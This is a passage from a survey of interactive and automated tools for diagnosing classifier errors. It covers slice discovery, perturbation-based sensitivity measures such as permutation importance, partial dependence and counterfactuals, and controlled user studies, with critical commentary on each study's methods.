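Nine of the 13 participants used the map, mostly those with more experience in subgroup analysis. Six of them used it to discard slices that covered nearly the same passengers, and one reduced five slices to three without losing coverage. Another said he would have thought his slices were representative without the map, but with it he could see that "many errors are missing". Six of the 13 found the map hard to understand at first, and five had trouble with the ranking criteria.

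Five participants wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or to features that were only correlated with the real cause. Divisi's use of two datasets only partly addresses this. Users reorder the slices by their results on the evaluation set, so the top slices may still be there partly by luck. A third dataset, held back until the user has chosen the final slices, would provide a cleaner check.

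The researchers chose the dataset and did not compare Divisi with another method. The study shows that data scientists can use the tool and find its results interesting, but not that it helps them find more real failures or build better models afterwards.

### Images and text

Photographs and free text do not come with features such as age or income. Sivaraman and colleagues created features for text by sorting the words in a set of chatbot prompts into 5,000 groups of related words. Each group became a feature that was present or absent in a prompt. The data included two responses to each prompt, each labeled safe or unsafe. Both responses were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that contained words for law enforcement and also "law" or "laws". The figure was 80% for the enforcement words alone and 52% for the law words alone, so the enforcement words accounted for most of the pattern. The search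 took about six seconds.

Most methods for images use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to items so that similar items get similar numbers. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, embeds images and text in the same space, so a program can search for images that match a phrase.

Domino, presented by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues in 2022, uses embeddings to find groups of similar images with similar errors. It assumes that the images come from several overlapping groups and adjusts the groups to fit the data as well as possible. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, give a formula for how well group j fits an image with embedding u, correct label y and prediction ŷ:

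P(group j) × P(u | group j) × [P(y | group j) × P(ŷ | group j)]^γ

The program adds this up over the groups, takes the logarithm and sums the result over all images. With γ = 0, it would group images by appearance alone. A higher γ gives more weight to the labels and predictions, so images of the same object with the same wrong prediction are more likely to end up in the same group. Domino then uses CLIP to find a phrase that describes each group. Domino needs no access to the classifier's internals because the embeddings come from a separate network.

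PlaneSpot reduces each image's embedding to two numbers, then looks for groups of errors in the resulting plane. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that it matched existing methods and often did better.

Such methods find groups, but somebody still has to work out what the images have in common and whether that explains the errors. *VibE* helps with this by clustering images by their CLIP embeddings and having GPT-4 summarise captions from each cluster. It also gives GPT-4 captions from the ten images where the model did worst and the ten where it did best, and prompts it to identify what distinguishes the two sets. The user can then search the whole dataset for a suggested cause, such as "hats", and compare the results with other images, using confidence intervals.

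Six engineers tried VibE on models for generating 3D objects, reconstructing faces and detecting objects. For object detection, the worst cluster contained 109 images, mostly of fruit in markets. A search for "fruit in market" found 77 of them, and the model did not perform significantly worse than average on the rest. The engineer looked at the images and found that the labels sometimes outlined each banana and sometimes the whole pile. The apparent failure came largely from these inconsistent labels, which she could not have discovered from performance figures alone.

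In the face-reconstruction case, the worst cluster consisted mostly of photographs of one woman, although it seemed to be about headscarves and glasses. The engineer searched for headscarves and hats across the dataset and found that the model did worse on those images too. If the search results included the woman's photographs, leaving them out would have made the check stronger. The search is also unreliable for phrases with numbers or negations, such as "not wearing a hat", because CLIP handles them poorly.

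*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a similar system for object detectors. Because a detector may fail on one object and succeed on another in the same picture, VISLIX makes an embedding for each detected or missed object and its surroundings. It clusters the errors, then adds nearby correct detections to calculate precision and recall for each cluster. Language models write an explanation, and users can create their own slices by selecting an area of the map or typing a phrase.

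Six experts tried the system for the first time. In a car detector's results, they found groups of errors at airports and around buses and motorcycles. In a person detector's results, one expert noticed a dense group of errors that the algorithm had not reported as a slice. The pictures showed people with horses, and the detector's precision there was only 32%.

Another expert wanted to know whether snow affected the car detector. The resulting slice had a precision of 38% and a recall of 27%, but it contained just five false alarms and eight missed cars, which means only three correct detections. The recall can't be fairly compared with the detector's average of 78%, because the search started from errors and added correct detections only if they were close to one of them. It may have left out many snowy scenes where the detector worked. A better test would collect all the pictures with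 snow first and then count the errors.

The written explanations were sometimes wrong. VISLIX attributed one group of errors to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but more likely these objects hid part of the dog. The slices were still useful for retraining. Yan and colleagues trained the person detector further on pictures similar to eight slices the experts had saved. Its average precision rose from 0.754 to about 0.788, while the same amount of extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. However, they measured these results on the same images in which the experts had found the slices, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

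A person can also help by confirming which errors belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested this on online comments that other people had already sorted into slices. Their program learns to recognise a slice from a few examples, then requests labels for the comments it classifies with the least confidence. For comments that readers had marked with "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Comments that mention women or Christians were easier to recognise, probably because they share particular words. Accuracy can overstate performance if the slice is rare. The version tested was not strictly black-box because it used a language model's internal representations, but embeddings from a separate network could replace them.

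*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) depends more directly on a model's structure. It works only with models that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a picture of a mole, and then base the diagnosis on them. It changes the predicted concepts to see which ones cause the errors. This ties the explanation to the model's own calculations, but the method doesn't work with most existing classifiers.

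### Tests with known failures

To measure how well a search works, researchers need to know what it should find. Plumb and colleagues built a test called SpotCheck, which uses artificial images to train classifiers with known weaknesses, so researchers can vary one factor at a time. How well the search methods did depended on the number of weaknesses in a classifier and the features that defined them. Experiments with real photographs supported these findings. Researchers later tested with users whether people can make sense of the groups that the methods find.

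Liu and colleagues planted failures in chest X-ray classifiers. One classifier learned to associate medical devices with the absence of a collapsed lung. Another saw very few side views of patients with enlarged hearts, and a third learned from data in which 30% of the labels for one group were wrong. The researchers extended Domino to use doctors' reports and technical information about each image (metadata) as well as the X-rays. They ran each experiment 100 times.

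The measure was precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted one. The last row, which involves no search for slices, shows the share of all misclassified images that had the planted property.

| Information used | Medical devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
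| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No slice search | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata alone did best on the side views because it records the angle of each X-ray. It did worst on the wrong labels, where more than half of the runs produced no valid slice and only three of the seven combinations that Liu and colleagues tried were better than no search. The scores are also inflated, because each run produced up to five slices and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted failure. A hospital checking a real classifier would not know which slice to trust.

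Scores also depend heavily on the test, so a method that does well on one dataset may be of little use on another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *GH-ESD* that Domino had perfect precision at 10 on Waterbirds, a dataset where classifiers tend to fail on water birds photographed on land and land birds photographed on water. On NICO++, which contains more varied objects and settings, it scored only 0.24 to 0.27.

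Their own method, GH-ESD, starts with possible explanations instead of clusters. A language model lists reasons a detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each explanation, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps an explanation if errors become more common as the score rises. It looks for the steepest rise among many overlapping ranges of scores, which makes it more likely to find one by chance. But a version that used rank correlations did about as well and remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

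To test the method, three experienced researchers examined the errors of several detectors on over 12,000 images and defined 21 slices for object detection, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and rubbish containers that look like trucks. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices and to 21 more for a related task. GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches for combinations of simple tags. Of the 102 candidates GH-ESD produced, 74% related to a listed slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. These percentages may be biased towards GH-ESD because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had helped to write its explanations, also judged whether the candidates were related.

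The slices in this test come from real errors, so the test is more realistic than one with planted failures, but it covers only what the three researchers listed. They replaced every prediction outside those slices with the correct answer so that unknown errors would not affect a method's score. If the detectors also failed on wet roads and nobody had listed that, all their predictions there would appear correct in the dataset, and no method could find the problem.

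## Perturbation experiments: testing sensitivity by changing inputs

Slice searches select instances that already exist. They might show that a classifier refuses most loan applicants with short credit histories, but those applicants may also be younger and poorer, and the classifier may be responding to those differences instead. Charts of existing predictions have the same weakness. According to slides hosted by IISE, an association of industrial engineers, a plot of average predictions against one feature mixes that feature's effect with the effects of correlated features.

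A user who can query the classifier can lengthen one applicant's credit history, keep everything else the same, and look at the new prediction. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference must come from the change. Such changes are called perturbations. Their drawback is that they may produce an applicant who could not exist.

### Three ways to measure a response

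Permutation importance measures how much worse a classifier does when one feature stops being informative. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trace it to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. The user shuffles the feature's values among the instances, runs the classifier again and calculates:

importance = average loss after shuffling − average loss before

Suppose a classifier predicts that anyone who earns at least $30,000 will repay a loan, and each error counts as a loss of 1.

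| True outcome | Income | Prediction | Shuffled income | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $20,000 | Default | $40,000 | Repay (wrong) |
| Default | $25,000 | Default | $20,000 | Default |
| Repay | $40,000 | Repay | $25,000 | Default (wrong) |
| Repay | $50,000 | Repay | $50,000 | Repay |

The average loss rises from 0 to 0.5, so the importance of income is 0.5. A feature that the classifier ignores has an importance of 0, because shuffling it changes no predictions. One shuffle can be unrepresentative, so averaging several is better. The score describes one classifier, not the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same feature can get different scores from different models. That makes the measure useful for comparing two classifiers of equal accuracy.

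Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with the value of a feature. For a value v and N instances, it is:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(instance i with the feature set to v)

Here f is the classifier's output and the sum covers all N instances. In an example in *Data-Driven Healthcare*, Perer sets the body mass index (BMI) of eight patients to 30 and leaves their other data unchanged. The classifier then predicts that seven of the eight are sick, so PD(30) = 7/8, or 0.875. Repeating this for other BMI values produces a curve.

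The average can hide opposite responses. If a higher BMI raises the predicted risk from 0.2 to 0.8 for half the patients and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 for the other half, the curve is flat at 0.5. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, therefore proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw a separate line for each instance.

A nearest counterfactual is the most similar input that gets a different prediction. In the What-If Tool, it is always an existing instance. The tool finds it in three steps:

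1. Keep only the instances whose prediction differs from that of the selected one.
2. For each numerical feature, divide the difference by the feature's standard deviation. For each categorical feature, count 0 if the values match. Otherwise, count the probability that two random instances share a value.
3. Add up the results and choose the instance with the smallest total. (Users can also choose to combine them as a straight-line distance.)

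In the example below, the standard deviation is 14 years for age and 12 for weekly hours. Half of the people are married, 30% are single and 20% are divorced, so two random people share a marital status with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

| | Age | Weekly hours | Marital status | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 40 | 40 | Married | |
| First accepted person | 47 | 46 | Married | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.00 |
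| Second accepted person | 40 | 46 | Single | 0 + 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.88 |

The second accepted person is the nearest counterfactual. Oddly, under this rule, a difference in a categorical feature with many values can add very little distance. If 1,000 police officers each made the same number of stops, a different officer would add only 0.001. This may help explain why students who used the tool on police searches often got counterfactuals that differed in little except the officer.

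Other tools construct a new input instead of looking for an existing one. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes one of these, *DECE* (2021), in an overview of interactive tools. *DECE* automatically generates counterfactuals that are meant to be valid, meaning that they change the prediction, and different from one another.

### Editing inputs in Prospector and the What-If Tool

Calculating these measures once takes a few lines of code. Interactive tools are meant to let people ask a follow-up question as soon as they see a result. In *Interacting with Predictions*, Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) presented Prospector, an interactive tool for exploring partial dependence, which they tried out with data scientists who were predicting diabetes from medical records.

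When a user selects a patient, Prospector draws a coloured bar for each feature. The colours show the predicted risk at each possible value, and a circle marks the patient's value. Dragging the circle changes the value and immediately updates the prediction. If there are many features, the user can sort the bars by how much a change would affect the prediction, and white circles then mark suggested changes.

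In one of Perer's examples, the predicted risk falls from 0.95 to 0.45 when the patient's BMI goes from 22 to 20 and the glucose level from 160 to 140. Because both values changed, the result does not show how much each contributed. The user would also have to change each value separately, and the two effects might not add up to the joint one.

Prospector also draws partial dependence curves for the whole dataset, which can expose faults in the data that a list of important features would not reveal. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes a curve in which predicted risk rose with glucose but dropped sharply around the average level. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients had exactly the average value. Someone had filled in missing test results with the average, so most of these patients' recorded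 values did not reflect their real glucose levels.

The What-If Tool lets users edit inputs, find nearest counterfactuals, view partial dependence and compare two models. Users can change, add or delete feature values, replace an image, or duplicate an instance to try several small changes side by side. With two classifiers loaded, the tool plots one model's scores against the other's, much as Manifold does, so that disagreements stand out.

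The census record with a capital gain of $3,411 was one of the records on which the two models disagreed. A simple linear classifier predicted a high income, while the neural network predicted a low one. Wexler and colleagues plotted both models' scores against capital gains on one chart. The linear classifier's score rose steadily, while the neural network's dipped at small gains.

Users could miss that dip with the default settings, which calculate a numerical curve at ten evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values in the data. Capital gains in these records go up to about $100,000, so the points would be about $11,000 apart and would skip the small gains. Users can enter a narrower range, but they need a reason to do so, such as the puzzling counterfactual in this case.

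### Newer tools and text classifiers

The What-If Tool's latest release dates from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* page. Several newer tools cover some of the same functions. *PDPilot* is for models with too many features for anyone to look at every plot. It ranks and filters partial dependence and ICE plots, and groups ICE lines with similar shapes. The user can highlight one group and see where its members lie in the plots for other features.

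Text can't be changed with sliders, so it needs different edits. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for language models in which users rewrite an input and see the new prediction. The tool can also produce variants automatically, for example by swapping words or translating a sentence into another language and back. It can show two models, or two versions of a sentence, side by side.

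Tenney and colleagues used the Language Interpretability Tool to check how a classifier of film reviews handled negation. The classifier got all 56 test sentences containing "not" right, but it could have done so by treating "not" as a sign of a bad review. They therefore edited one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Keeping "not" but changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive, so the classifier did not simply lower the score whenever it saw "not". This was only one review, and a user would need to try similar edits on many more before trusting the classifier with negation.

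In a second case, they used a ready-made set of sentences that differ in their pronouns. The model had to decide whether the pronoun referred to a person named by their job, such as "the technician", or to someone else. When the pronoun did refer to the worker and the job was one done mostly by men, the model was right 83% of the time with male pronouns and 37.5% of the time with female ones.

Writing such variants by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *FitCF* (2025) gives a language model a text, the classifier's prediction and the words that seem to have influenced it, and asks for the smallest edit that would change the prediction. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on two datasets. Edits by language models read naturally but often failed to change the prediction. Older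 methods that replace individual words were better at changing it, but they used the classifier's internals. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a query tool can also run each edit through the classifier and discard those that don't change the prediction.

Some displays can be mistaken for a model's output on a changed input. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It can show the score with some contributions subtracted, without running the model again. The interface warns users not to read the adjusted score as what the model would predict without those features.

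### Same accuracy, different plays

Perturbations can also cover a whole test set at once, as in the experiment on early modern plays that Gleicher and colleagues analysed with Boxer. They used 554 plays dated from 1470 to 1660 and kept 20% of them, about 111, as a test set. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, used five linguistic features to label each play as a comedy, history, tragedy or tragicomedy. The researchers gave the classes different weights in training because some genres were rare.

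For each feature, they made a dataset with two copies of every play, one with the feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. They used the classifier's results for the unaltered plays as the baseline.

Changing the feature for negativity made the classifier much worse, while changing either "person property" or "direct address" left its accuracy about the same. Gleicher and colleagues then marked the plays that the baseline had classified correctly in one colour and those it had got wrong in another. After the change to direct address, the classifier was right and wrong on largely the same plays as before. After the change to person property, it was right on 20% of the plays that the baseline had got wrong. Since its overall accuracy was about the same, it must also have got wrong some plays that the baseline had got right. An analyst who looked only at the metrics would have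 missed this sensitivity to person property.

Accuracy missed this because it records only the difference between gains and losses. Suppose the baseline had classified 60 of 100 plays correctly:

| | Altered run right | Altered run wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Baseline wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The altered run corrects 8 of the 40 errors (20%) and makes 8 new ones, so accuracy stays at 60% even though the result changed for 16 plays. Permutation importance based on error counts can also miss such changes, because its score is 0 when a shuffle corrects as many predictions as it spoils.

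The share of predictions that changed is also an aggregate number, but it would have exposed the problem. In this example it would be at least 16%, and higher if some plays went from one wrong genre to another. Calculating it doesn't require correct labels. Boxer's advantage is that it also lets the user see which plays were classified differently and what they have in common.

The test set was small, so the 20% figure might be quite different for other plays. The features can also be compared fairly only if they were changed by similar amounts, for instance the same fraction of each feature's standard deviation. A larger change would move more plays across a genre boundary even if the classifier weighted both features equally.

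### Inputs that could not exist

The main objection to perturbation is that features depend on one another. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column would produce pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them would be extrapolations, and the importance score would depend partly on those predictions.

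Hooker and Mentch measured this effect on simulated data with ten features of known importance, five of which had equal weight. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20% greater. Plain linear models still gave the right order, because a straight line continues the same way outside the data.

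More complicated linear models lose this protection. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston house prices with a regression that also included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the average squared error by about 220, whereas guessing the average price for every house would have given a total error of only 84, the variance of the prices. When they kept the shuffled values consistent with the other features, the increase fell to 0.72 and two different features ranked as the most important. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

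The objection also applies to newer visual tools. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) demonstrates one on data about Titanic passengers. Sex and passenger class were the main factors in the explanations of two individual predictions, but sex ranked well below class and age in the measure for the whole dataset. One possible reason is that the tool stores sex as two columns, "female" and "male". A method that varies each column separately creates passengers who are both female and male, or neither, and splits the effect of sex between the two columns.

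Editing one instance by hand carries the same risk. Wexler and colleagues suggest asking whether a person would have got a loan "if she were male instead of female". A user who changes only the sex of a married woman in the census records may leave "wife" in another column. Wexler and colleagues criticise Prospector for relying on features being independent, but their own partial dependence plots also change one feature and hold the rest fixed.

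A classifier's predictions for unusual altered inputs are real outputs, and they matter if it might receive such inputs in use, through typing errors or deliberate manipulation. But they are a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary cases.

### Keeping the changes realistic

Small changes are the simplest remedy, since a slightly altered play is still much like a real one. Gleicher and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer such experiments to reading a model's coefficients. Yelp's *Now You See Me* (2020) applies the idea in a "nearby" version of ICE plots, which focuses on behaviour close to each instance's actual value. But small changes can miss large effects. If a classifier refuses everyone with debts above $50,000 and nobody in the test set owes more than $30,000, adding $1,000 to each person's debt will not reveal the rule.

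Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots build a curve from the effects of small changes in an input. To plot BMI, a program takes the patients with a BMI between 20 and 25, calculates each patient's prediction with BMI set to 20 and then to 25, and averages the differences. It does the same for the patients in each of the other ranges, then adds up the averages to draw the curve. Each patient's BMI changes only slightly, but the result depends on how the user divides BMI into ranges. Borgonovo and colleagues turned these plots into two importance scores, but one was far from the correct values in a simulation where those values were known.

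Conditional sampling allows larger changes but draws the new value from those that are plausible given the instance's other features. Borgonovo and colleagues predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. They first convert the data to a standard scale so that no new value falls outside the observed range. This method reproduces the original pattern of the data exactly only if the features depend on one another in a particular mathematical form, called a Gaussian copula, which real data may not follow.

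Conditional sampling also measures a different quantity, which is how much a feature adds to the information in the others. Two nearly identical features therefore both look unimportant, even if the classifier relies on them heavily. In the simulation with ten features, the correct conditional importance of one feature was 0.167 when it was independent and 0.033 when it had a correlation of 0.9 with another, although its weight in the formula for the outcome was the same both times. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023), which compares shuffling a feature with leaving it out, likewise notes that the two methods measure different things when features are correlated, and that the better choice may be debatable.

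Hooker and Mentch also recommend retraining the model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it. In their test on bike rentals, temperature seemed important when they shuffled its values in an already trained model but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because other features carried similar information. Retraining shows whether a new model could do without temperature, so an auditor who wants to know whether the existing model uses it needs a different test.

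Designers can restrict which edits count as counterfactuals. Prospector greys out values known to be impossible and moves the slider back if someone selects one. This catches an impossible value of a single feature, such as a negative age, but it can miss an impossible combination of two values that are each possible. The What-If Tool avoids this problem by returning real instances, but these usually differ from the original in several features at once.

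Generative models restrict the changes less rigidly. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that use both an image and a text, such as a medical report. One model generates changes to the image and another generates changes to the text. Both are trained on realistic examples, and the classifier's scores guide the choice among the changes. The edits are only as realistic as the models can make them. Because the two models are trained separately, an edited report may also fail to match the edited image, which is another instance of the problem of correlated features.

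### Sensitivity and causation

Even a perfectly realistic edit shows only how the classifier responds. Lowering a patient's glucose in Prospector lowers the predicted risk, but this does not show that a drug with the same effect on glucose would prevent diabetes. The dip in predicted risk at the average glucose level, for example, came from how someone had filled in missing data rather than from patients' health. A real treatment would also change other things, such as weight and blood pressure, that the edited record holds fixed.

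The word "counterfactual" contributes to the confusion. Wexler and colleagues acknowledge that they use it differently from Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation. In Pearl's sense, a counterfactual is what would have happened if something in the world had been different, with all the consequences of that difference. Working that out requires a causal model, such as the graphs in Silva and D-BIAS.

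A classifier may ignore a true cause because another feature carries the same information, so an unchanged prediction does not show that a feature has no effect in the world. Even if changing an applicant's sex never alters the prediction, the classifier may still disadvantage women through proxies such as marital status.

Gleicher and colleagues hoped to learn about their classifier and about how language relates to genre in early modern drama. The experiment shows that this classifier's decisions on some plays depend on person property. Another classifier with the same accuracy might depend on it less, so a literary scholar would want to see the same sensitivity in several different models before treating it as a clue about the plays.

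## Controlled studies: do the tools help people reach correct answers?

In a controlled study, researchers give every participant the same tasks, judge the answers, and usually compare the tool with another way of doing the work. Most worked cases don't include this comparison.

In some tasks, participants only have to read a fact off the screen, such as which label a classifier gets wrong most often. In others, they have to work out something the screen doesn't show, such as what kinds of photograph a classifier will fail on in future.

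### Alternatives to the confusion matrix

*Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested a chart to replace the confusion matrix for classifiers with more than two labels. The chart shows colour-coded bars, boxes and histograms of scores for the labels side by side. Users can estimate common metrics from it, see how the scores of individual instances are distributed and open the underlying data. Practitioners assessed performance significantly faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix.

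This is evidence that people read performance better from the new chart, but not that they then build or choose better classifiers. *MLMC* notes that the layout becomes impractical with many labels or many classifiers and doesn't suit instances with several labels at once.

Part of the advantage may come from the confusion matrix itself, which many people find hard to read. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019) compared it with a simpler chart of their own. They tested participants at three levels of expertise and found that people mixed up actual and predicted labels. This mistake can greatly change a result. The imaginary classifier B had a recall of 55% and a precision of 92%, so someone who wants its recall but divides the true positives by the column total instead of the row total gets 92%.

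Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, interviewed 7 people and surveyed 102. They found that both the terms and the layout of confusion matrices caused trouble, then tried four redesigns. Flow charts, which make the direction of reading clear, helped most with objective understanding. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), which adopted two of the designs, reports that people also liked the flow chart best, followed by a bar chart.

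### Classifiers that assign several labels

A confusion matrix is much harder to use when an instance can have more than one label. A short sound recording, for example, might contain both a child's voice and a woman's. The matrix then has to treat each combination of labels as a separate label. Seven labels can form 128 combinations, and 80 of these occurred in the data that *MLMC* used for its performance study, so each classifier's matrix had 80 rows and 80 columns, or 6,400 cells.

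The MLMC tool avoids combinations. It draws a bar for each classifier's F1 on each label, plots precision against recall, and displays a grid of how similar the classifiers' outputs are. The grid uses the Jaccard index, which for a single instance is:

labels that both classifiers assigned / labels that at least one of them assigned

If one classifier labels a recording "child" and "female" and another labels it "child" and "male", they share one of the three distinct labels, so the index is 0.33. The grid shows the average index over all instances. Another view shows which labels each classifier gave to a single instance, but the researchers left it out of the test because the confusion matrix has no equivalent.

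Six male students at master's or doctoral level answered five questions about five classifiers and 816 recordings. They used both MLMC and a spreadsheet of the 80-by-80 matrices, with three students starting on each. The spreadsheet had shaded cells and ready-made totals, and participants could edit it and consult outside resources.

| Question | Correct with spreadsheet | Correct with MLMC | Where MLMC displays the answer |
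|---|---|---|---|
| Which classifier is best? | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | F1 bars |
| Which classifier is most similar to a given one? | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Similarity grid |
| Does a given classifier make more false positives or more false negatives? | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Precision and recall plot |
| On which label does it make the fewest errors, relatively? | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | F1 bars |
| On which label does it make the most? | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | F1 bars |
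| Total | 19 of 30 | 29 of 30 | |

Participants took an average of 23 minutes to answer all five questions with the spreadsheet and just under 3 minutes with MLMC. They were also more confident in the answers they gave using MLMC.

The gain in speed is more certain than the gain in accuracy. All six people were at least three times as fast with MLMC, and if the tools were equally fast, one of them would win six times out of six only about 3% of the time. Five people scored higher with MLMC, but the sixth answered everything correctly with the spreadsheet and then missed a question with MLMC. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. (Both figures ignore the size of the differences, which were mostly large.)

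The spreadsheet was also a weak baseline. Each label appears in half of all possible label combinations, so anyone counting the errors on "child" had to find and add up cells scattered across the matrix, whereas MLMC showed the totals. A table of F1 scores for seven labels and five classifiers has only 35 numbers and would have been enough to answer at least three of the questions. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of the charts from the benefit of having per-label numbers already calculated.

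The participant who gave the one wrong answer with MLMC overlooked the similarity grid and chose the classifier whose F1 scores were closest to those of the given one. The researchers consider this approach arguably valid, but two classifiers with the same F1 on every label can still make their errors on different recordings.

### Grouping predictions by which models agree

Panavas and colleagues built SetMLVis to show such overlaps directly. It sorts predictions into sets according to which models made them. Panavas and colleagues give four conditions for doing this:

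1. There is more than one model.
2. The models make predictions on exactly the same data.
3. Their outputs have a common format.
4. A clear rule determines whether two predictions agree.

Two classifiers agree on a case if they predict the same label. For other models, someone has to decide how close predictions must be to count as agreeing. In an example with house prices, predictions agree if they are within $10,000 of each other. That rule can be ambiguous with three models. If they predict $400,000, $408,000 and $416,000, the middle prediction agrees with both of the others, but those two don't agree with each other.

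SetMLVis compares object detectors, which draw a rectangle around each object they find. To decide whether two rectangles mark the same object, it divides the area they share by the total area they cover. For example, two squares with sides of 10, one shifted sideways by 5, share an area of 50 and cover 150, so the result is 0.33. They count as the same detection if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. A high threshold can therefore make models appear to disagree when they have found the same object. Panavas and colleagues advise using a lower threshold for matching models with each other than for scoring them against the ground truth.

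The main chart has a bar for each combination of models that made a matching detection. With four models there are 15 possible combinations. Users can click a bar to see the images, or use a query panel to specify which models should have made the detection, which should not, and which don't matter.

Eight graduate students in computer science tried SetMLVis and FiftyOne, a widely used open-source program that has similar image views and controls but doesn't display sets. They had five minutes for each task and worked with six images, each with about 40 detections.

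| Task | Correct with FiftyOne | Correct with SetMLVis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the two models that share the most detections | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Find a car that two models detect and two miss | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find errors in two images that only one model makes | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find three false positives by one model and describe what connects them | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Find and describe three objects that all four models get wrong | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
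| Total | 26 of 40 (65%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |

In nine cases a participant got a task right only with SetMLVis, and in no case only with FiftyOne. Panavas and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004, which is the probability that nine independent coin tosses would all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁹. But the cases aren't independent, because the study had eight participants and one person could account for several cases. Seven of the nine also came from two tasks. The researchers chose eight participants partly because a power analysis suggested five would be enough. They later found a mistake in the analysis, and correcting it showed that they needed more than eight.

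Two of the paper's authors graded the answers. Most tasks had many possible solutions, which left the graders room for judgement, and they presumably knew which tool each participant was using.

It is also unclear which part of SetMLVis helped. Nearly every participant worked mainly with the query panel and paid less attention to the chart of sets. Adding a query panel to FiftyOne might have brought much of the same improvement. Several participants preferred FiftyOne for a closer look at a single model.

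With FiftyOne, participants had to count shared detections image by image to find the two most similar models, and nobody finished in time. One participant realized that equal totals didn't help, asking, "how do I know that they are the same true positives?" SetMLVis matches the detections, yet five of the eight participants still got this task wrong. The tool displayed correct counts for their queries, but participants often asked for detections that two models had made and the other two had not, when they needed all the detections the two models shared. If two models both detect 50 cars and a third also detects 40 of them, that query returns 10 cars instead of 50.

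These results may not carry over fully to classifiers, because matching two columns of labels takes only one line of code. Participants reported a much lower workload when SetMLVis matched hundreds of overlapping rectangles for them, which is exhausting to do by eye.

### From a group of errors to a claim about the model

In the SetMLVis study, participants could succeed at the fourth task by describing something that three errors had in common. Nobody checked whether the model did worse on other images of that kind. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports such a check for two of the slice-finding algorithms described earlier, Domino and PlaneSpot.

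They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and picked five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The study then had three steps:

1. Each algorithm produced four slices per object. For comparison, the researchers also drew four sets of random errors per object, which made 60 groups of images in all.
2. Fifteen computer-science students looked at 12 groups each, without knowing where a group came from. They saw 20 images from each, with the network's misses marked, and described in words a type of image on which it does badly. One such description was "broccoli on pizza".
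3. The researchers gathered a sample of photographs that fitted each description and ran the network on them. They counted the description as correct if the network found the object at least 20 percentage points less often than in typical photographs of it.

They found enough photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among these, 73% of the descriptions for Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's slices and 35% for the random errors.

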